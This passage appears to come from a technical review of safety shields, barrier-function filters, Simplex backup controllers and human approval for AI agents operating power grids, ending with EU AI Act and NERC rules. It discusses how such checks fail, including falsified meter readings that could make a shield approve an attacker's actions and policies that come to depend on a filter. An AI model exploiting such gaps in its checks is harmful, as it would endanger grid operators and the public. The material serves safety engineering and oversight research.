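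Longer simulations also depend on forecasts of load and wind, which become less accurate further ahead. However far ahead the shield simulates, a problem may first appear one step after the simulation ends.

Checking for outages can be worth the extra computation. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) compared an agent that looks for actions that would keep the grid secure after any single outage with a greedy agent that considers only the intact grid. Without outages, both completed almost every day. When lines failed unexpectedly, the agent that checked for outages completed 92.4 per cent of days and the greedy one 81.8 per cent. The first agent handed control to the greedy one during outages, so its advantage came from leaving the grid better prepared.

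The benefit was smaller on the 118-bus grid. When *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* added single-outage checks for the agent's ten highest-ranked actions, median survival rose only from 1,293 to 1,299 steps. A second measure, which first takes the median for each scenario, rose more, from 1,479 to 1,566. The agent drops the outage checks when the grid is most vulnerable. If all ten actions would leave the grid open to an overload after some outage, it goes back to considering only the intact grid.

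Designers can do part of this check in advance. De Mol and colleagues removed every substation arrangement in which a busbar has exactly one power line. Each busbar in use then has at least two lines, so losing one never cuts off the generators and loads attached to that busbar. This holds at every level of load because it depends only on the connections, and it takes no computing time during operation. But the remaining line can still overload, and the protection no longer holds if one of the two lines is already out of service.

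### Barrier functions

For continuous actions, a designer can put the look-ahead into a formula. In the example, let F be the flow and n the number of increases still to come, and define

h = 100 − 2n − F

The value h is the highest safe flow minus the current flow. It starts at 96 − 95 = 1. Waiting makes it 98 − 100 = −2, so a shield that requires h to stay at or above zero would reject waiting after simulating one step. Reducing the flow by 3 MW keeps h at 1. The generator can always make this reduction, so there is always a safe action as long as h starts at or above zero.

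A control barrier function is a function of this kind. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the boundary, and the controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and at the boundary h may not fall any further. If some permitted action satisfies the inequality at every point in the region, the system can stay inside for good.

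Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, applied this method to frequency and voltage, using detailed grid models that keep the power-flow equations. Their filter can wrap around any controller, including a learned policy, though they tested it with conventional ones. At each step, it solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + κ‖ξ‖²

Here u₀ is the controller's command, u is the corrected command, and ξ measures how far each barrier condition falls short. The large weight κ makes the filter avoid shortfalls when it can. The guarantee applies when ξ is zero. When no permitted command satisfies every condition, ξ is above zero and the filter can only limit the shortfall.

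Both cases occurred in simulations of the 39-bus grid. When load rose by 15 per cent in one second, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation, as measured by the barrier function, by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it. When load rose by 20 per cent over two seconds, the simulation without the filter collapsed after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, it ran for the full 3.8 seconds, although voltages still left the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 pu. The filter was therefore valuable for preventing a collapse, but it could not guarantee safe voltages.

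Albustami and colleagues also proved in advance that frequency on the 39-bus grid would stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal for 2.5 seconds after a 2 per cent rise in load, even if the load differed from its forecast by up to 1 per cent. The calculation took about eight minutes. They had to choose the set of disturbances carefully because, in their smaller four-generator test system, limiting only how fast the load and its rates of change could vary would have allowed load swings thousands of times larger than the load itself.

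Even so, the method is close to its present limits. In the hardest test, the filter had 20 milliseconds for each step. It took 15.4 milliseconds on average but sometimes as long as 86.9. Preparing the equations for a 140-bus grid did not finish in a practical time. The theory also leaves out the hard limits and deadbands in real generator controls.

Some designers use barriers only during training, so nothing checks the policy's actions in operation. The barrier is a penalty that grows without bound as the system nears a limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) notes that setting this penalty well requires knowing how the system behaves, and that the resulting policies tend to be too cautious.

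### Choosing the nearest safe action

A filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one performs a projection. If the policy in the example proposes to wait, the nearest safe action is a reduction of 2 MW, which gives a flow of 98 MW. At the second step, the generator must make its full reduction of 3 MW, and the line ends at exactly 100 MW. The nearest safe action usually lies at the edge of the safe set, so even a small forecast error would overload the line.

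*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) warns of "projection dependence", in which a policy never learns the limits because the projection always corrects it. Such a policy would be particularly dangerous if the filter failed. The paper's remedy is to rely on projection early in training and gradually shift responsibility to the policy.

The distance between two actions is less meaningful for switching. Malik measures it by counting control changes, but two actions that differ by a single busbar assignment can push the current on a line in opposite directions. The nearest admissible action may therefore undo the intended effect of the policy's original action.

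### Handing control to a verified backup

Another approach, called a Simplex architecture, leaves the policy's actions unchanged until one of them would lead to a state from which a simpler backup controller could no longer keep the system safe. The backup then takes over. Engineers have to prove that the backup can keep the system safe, but they don't need a proof about the neural network.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used it to control the voltage of a solar inverter. The main controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the backup was a conventional droop controller. The researchers computed a barrier function h for the droop controller. Whenever h is positive, the backup can keep the voltage within 3 per cent of its target from then on.

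Every 3.2 milliseconds, a decision module predicts the value of h at the end of the next step if the network's action goes ahead. It switches to the backup if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0

where ĥ is the prediction and λ is an upper limit on its error. It also switches if the system is so close to the edge of the modelled range that it could leave within one step. If neither condition holds, the next state is one the backup can handle. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system stays safe if it starts in such a state.

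The rule did not intervene too early. With a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, the module switched to the backup after an average of 127.4 steps, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. The trained network never triggered the switch in 100 ordinary runs on each of three microgrid set-ups, and it brought the voltage to its target faster than the backup did. Training had heavily penalised any action that would trigger the switch, which is one way to keep a controller from depending on the filter.

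The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states in each of the three set-ups for inputs that would make the network fail, and found eight, six and five such inputs. All 19 caused voltage violations without the switch, and none did with it. This is strong evidence for shields, because a hundred ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed failures this rare.

The proof still depends on λ being large enough. Damare and colleagues calculated it with a numerical optimiser that can stop at a local maximum, so their value could be too small unless every local maximum is also the global one. A network-wide switching policy would also need a backup with its own proof. The agent that never acts almost always failed on the 118-bus grid, so doing nothing would be a poor backup there. Returning to the original topology takes many steps, each of which could cause an overload. Marzari and colleagues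 write that methods using a neural network as the barrier function "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", because that network must be verified too.

### Errors in the measurements and the simulator

A shield can be no more reliable than the information it uses. Suppose the meter in the example reads 95 MW when the line carries 97 MW. The shield approves the two reductions because it predicts flows of 97 and 99 MW, but the actual flows are 99 and 101 MW. If the error could be as large as 2 MW, the shield would have to keep every predicted flow at or below 98 MW. The highest safe starting reading would then fall from 96 to 94 MW, so the shield could no longer guarantee safety from a reading of 95 MW.

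An adversary like the one that Tjhay and colleagues trained could exploit this dependence by falsifying the shield's readings. The shield would then simulate the wrong grid state and might approve the actions the attacker wanted. Separate meters for the shield would make such an attack harder. Damare and colleagues assume in their proof that the decision module knows the exact state, and they leave noise to future work.

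The limits in the simulator can be wrong as well. At Landesbergen, a shield that used E.ON Netz's own relay setting as its limit would have predicted the rise in current correctly and still approved the action, because the neighbour's relay tripped at a lower current.

Malik's tests could not reveal most errors of this kind, because the shield predicted outcomes with the same simulator that represented the grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute model, or a cautious approximation. Neural networks that predict power flows are fast, but those that Dogoulis and colleagues tested became much less accurate when a line was missing, which is when a shield matters most.

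Damare and colleagues derived the switching rule from a simplified model and tested it in a detailed simulator that engineers use for power equipment. Over 100 runs in each set-up, average voltage deviations between the two models were at most 0.12 per cent, and the largest single deviation was 0.21 per cent. These differences are small compared with the 3 per cent tolerance, but the proof does not account for them. The network ran on a separate computer, and its actions arrived one step late. The delay did not undermine the safety check, because the decision module ran inside the simulator and tested each late action against the current state.

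Even perfect information cannot help when no safe action exists. On the 118-bus grid, for example, no switching action could keep the grid running after the loss of one particular line. For a single barrier condition, Albustami and colleagues give an exact formula that shows whether any permitted command can satisfy it. Switching has no comparable formula, and there are too many possible actions to simulate them all. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) puts the number of possible topology actions on the 14-bus grid at 1.46 × 10^15, which would take about 46,000 years to simulate at a thousandth of a second each. When a shield finds no safe action on its short list, there may be none, or there may be one that the list left out.

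## Human approval in control rooms and the rules for grid AI

A human operator can catch some errors that an automated check misses, because a person can phone a power station or notice that a forecast doesn't match the meter readings. At the Dutch-German grid company TenneT, the GridOptions tool proposes topology changes, and an operator decides whether to make them.

### GridOptions at TenneT

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It does not use reinforcement learning. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a conventional search. The first version covered nine controllable substations in part of the Dutch 110 kV grid and planned the next day from forecasts of load and generation.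 The full search has five steps:

1. A fast DC calculation finds the line flows for every permitted topology at each time step, both with the grid intact and after single outages. At most three busbar couplers (switches that join a substation's busbars) may be open, and no single outage may split the grid.
2. A filter keeps topologies that stay within the limits for long stretches of the day.
3. A shortest-path algorithm combines these topologies into day-long strategies, trading line loading against the amount of switching. It runs many times with different weights on these goals.
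4. A selection step picks 20 to 30 strategies that differ from one another.
5. TenneT's usual power-flow program calculates the exact AC flows for the selected strategies, again including single outages.

The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can choose a strategy or keep all the couplers closed. The tool cannot operate any switches. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

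In the first deployment, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of strategies instead of running the whole search every day, because the search took too long and operators would have had to understand a new set of unfamiliar strategies each evening. The company recalculated the AC flows for the shortlist every day and planned to revise it about once a month after discussing new strategies with operators. A short list is easy to check in full against the next day's forecast, but the check covers only that forecast and only settled states of the grid. The developers list dynamic security, which concerns the swings between settled states, as a possible extension.

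An operator who can reject a tool's bad proposals may still miss a good plan that the tool never found. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) compares two search methods on TenneT data from a congested day. Without switching, the worst single outage that day would have loaded a line to 144 per cent of its limit. An exact algorithm found plans that kept every line below 100 per cent, some with only one topology change during the day. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate plans, found no such plan in 30 minutes. An operator who saw only the evolutionary algorithm's plans might have paid for redispatch unnecessarily.

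Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare either algorithm with GridOptions. Their exact algorithm also relies on DC flows, and they caution that a plan without DC overloads may still have problems with voltage, stability or protection settings.

GridOptions still had only eight users in 2025, all senior operators. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observations in TenneT's control room, describes the tool as in an early stage of development. In April 2026, LF Energy (2026), a foundation for open-source energy software, listed machine-learning-driven topology optimisation among TenneT's measures against congestion, but did not say how often operators used it.

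Other companies are at a similar stage. Planners at two European transmission operators are testing the optimiser described in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). In a review, NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found partly developed and operational tools at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage.

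### What an operator can catch

While Koster was observing the control room, the loading of one branch of the grid rose to 110 and then 120 per cent. The forecast had shown no congestion there. The senior operator simulated two switching options, but neither solved the problem, and redispatch would have taken too long. He therefore isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the overload but gave up N-1 security, and then arranged for two producers to reduce their output. Meanwhile, he found that the cause was a facility producing 70 MW after declaring an output of zero.

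GridOptions could have checked a strategy correctly against that forecast and still missed the overload. The operator had information from outside the forecast. He could also decide that temporarily losing N-1 security was better than letting the overload continue. A shield that strictly enforced N-1 would have blocked his solution.

The value of approval depends on how often the operator recognises a harmful proposal. Let p be the probability that a proposal is harmful, and q the probability that the operator approves it if it is. The probability that a harmful action goes ahead is then

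p × q

If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the operator misses a tenth of the harmful ones, the operator approves one harmful action per 10,000 proposals. But the miss rate varies with the situation. If half of the harmful proposals come in unfamiliar states, where the operator misses 80 per cent of them, and the operator still misses a tenth of the rest, the average miss rate rises to 45 per cent. The operator then approves 4.5 harmful actions per 10,000 proposals. If the tool and the operator rely on the same false measurement, the miss rate could be close to 100 per cent.

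Nobody appears to have measured q for GridOptions. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight of its users. Every operator completed the 11 small tasks, four of them without any help. Three operators also rated its usability at an average of 92 out of 100 and reported almost no workload. But the test included no poor proposals, so it does not show whether the operators would have noticed one.

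At two minutes each, reviewing 25 strategies would take 50 minutes. An operator has time for this the evening before, but not during a five-minute step. Koster found that operators under pressure sometimes watched only the charts of line loading. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong suggestion or to miss a problem because the software raised no alert. Operators who usually get solutions from a tool may also lose the skill to find their own.

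GridOptions shows operators the advantages and disadvantages of several strategies instead of recommending one, which is meant to reduce automation bias. This gives operators a reason to compare the strategies, but also more to read.

Operators know the strategies on a fixed shortlist, but after several unexpected outages the grid may be in a state that neither they nor the tool's designers have seen. Their experience is then a weaker safeguard, as it was for the dispatchers at Landesbergen in 2006. An operator can run a new simulation if there is time, but the decision then depends on the simulator again.

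### Agents that must warn before they fail

Operators would have fewer decisions to review if an agent acted alone and called for help only when it predicted it would fail. RTE tested this idea in its 2021 competition, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. Agents controlled a 36-substation grid for 24 week-long scenarios and could raise alarms for an imaginary operator.

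The organisers limited these alarms with an "attention budget". Each alarm used one point, and the budget regained 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but no more than about three every two days over a longer period. It also had to identify which of three areas of the grid was in danger.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal because an operator would have time to study the problem. For an alarm L minutes before the blackout, the score was

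100 × F × [1 − ((L − 35)/25)²]

F was 1 if the agent named the right area and about 2/3 if it named the wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its reported scores match the formula with the square.) An alarm 20 minutes before a blackout that named the wrong area therefore scored 100 × 2/3 × 0.64, or about 43. A scenario without a blackout scored 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

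| | Winning agent | Second-placed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Best valid alarms that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The figures for the right area come from the individual alarm scores. Guessing would have been right about three times in nine, so these agents did little to help an operator find the problem. In the three blackouts for which the winning agent had no valid alarm, its alarm came only ten minutes before the end. Such late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line. To warn of such a failure earlier, an agent would have to raise an alarm whenever the grid is vulnerable to an outage, which would soon use up its alarm budget.

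The winning agent raised roughly 83 alarms while running the grid for about 132 simulated days. Only about one in 17 gave valid warning of a blackout, although some of the others may have responded to dangers that the agent then avoided. At 35 minutes per alarm, an operator would spend an average of 22 minutes a day investigating them. An operator could spare that time, but after 16 alarms without a blackout, they may not take the next one seriously.

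More capable agents may fail in ways that are harder to predict. Marot and colleagues added simple alarm rules to two other agents, one that never acted and one that used simulation to choose actions. Both failed in all 24 month-long test scenarios. A rule based on disconnected and overloaded lines gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. Adding simulations of possible line losses raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The active agent solved some of the problems that set off alarms, and its remaining failures were more complex.

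No human operator took part in the scored scenarios. Agents earned points for the timing and location of their alarms, whether or not an operator could have prevented the blackout. The competition therefore measured how well agents predicted their own failures, but not how many blackouts their warnings would prevent.

### Removing the approval step

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, started with human approval and then removed it for one task. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes a tool that chooses which reserve energy to activate when generation and consumption do not match. Operators rarely used the tool while it only gave advice, partly because it took too much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that activates the energy itself. Operators now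 review the results regularly.

This task is easier to automate than switching because Swissgrid can often correct for activating too much energy with a later activation, while a wrong switching action can trip a line immediately. Steiner does not say whether the tool uses reinforcement learning and gives no error rates. His account is evidence that a grid company trusts an automated tool, but it does not show that the tool is safe in every state.

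### When only some participants use AI

AI tools may also affect one another when many companies use them. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, simulates companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. These companies, which the paper calls operators, take turns changing how much they produce or consume. The study measures their combined benefit, with a large penalty when supply and demand do not match.

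In the main experiment, companies with AI could choose from every available output or consumption level, while companies without it could choose only levels close to their current one. A company chose action a with probability proportional to

exp(T × u(a))

where u(a) is its benefit from the action and T sets how strongly it favours better actions. Poor choices were therefore unlikely but possible, and they become more likely as the number of poor options grows. Suppose the best action has a weight of 1 and every poor action has a weight of 0.001. With four poor actions to choose from, the company makes a poor choice about 0.4 per cent of the time. With 1,000 of them, it does so half the time.

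The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting. With three AI users among the producers and three among the buyers, the system reached the best outcome quickly and mostly stayed there. With six or more in each group, more runs fell into a much worse outcome and stayed there. A company with AI could make a mistake too large for the next company to correct, while companies without it could make only small ones.

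Tapia and colleagues also gave AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications, or a stronger tendency to choose the best action. None of these advantages caused the same harm. The harm therefore came from the combination of a wide choice of actions and occasional errors, and limiting AI users to small changes eliminated it.

These simulations are weak evidence about real grids. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they adapted, and their version omits line overloads and cascades. RAND's summary for general readers calls the model "a working power grid", which goes further than the paper does. The researchers recommend human oversight or limiting AI to less critical roles, but they did not simulate a human overseer. Their results more directly support limits on how far an AI system can change its output in one step.

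### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to the Act's introductory text, such components in critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function.

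A learned policy that switches lines to prevent overloads would probably qualify, since a wrong action could damage equipment or cause a blackout. The classification is less clear for software that mainly reduces costs, such as a tool that picks the cheapest reserve energy. GridOptions may not count as an AI system under the Act, because its search follows rules that people wrote. Human approval does not automatically exempt a tool. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work, but a tool whose proposals operators usually follow would have difficulty meeting this condition.

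The main duties for providers of high-risk systems concern testing, robustness and oversight:

- **Testing.** Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance and that suit its purpose. The remaining risk must be acceptable.
- **Robustness.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must also address deliberate manipulation of its inputs.
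- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

A frequency controller that acts within a second could comply with the oversight rule if operators can monitor and stop it, because the rule does not require a person to approve each action. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

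The Act accepts statistical evidence and does not require proof over all inputs. A provider could set a maximum failure rate and test whether the controller stays below it, although the result would hold only for the kinds of scenarios tested. A proof could strengthen the provider's case, particularly on robustness. Providers of high-risk systems in electricity supply can carry out the required assessment themselves, without an outside body.

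These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category.

### NERC's approach in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the transmission grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its operating standards mostly regulate the people and companies that run the grid, whatever software they use. PER-003 requires certified operators in real-time control positions. TOP-001 requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to act when it exceeds its limits. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require controls on software changes to systems that could quickly affect the grid.

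None of these standards requires proof that a learned policy is safe for every input or sets a maximum failure rate in tests. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it is non-binding guidance. A company that uses a learned controller remains responsible for keeping the grid within its limits and must decide for itself how much evidence it needs before trusting the controller.
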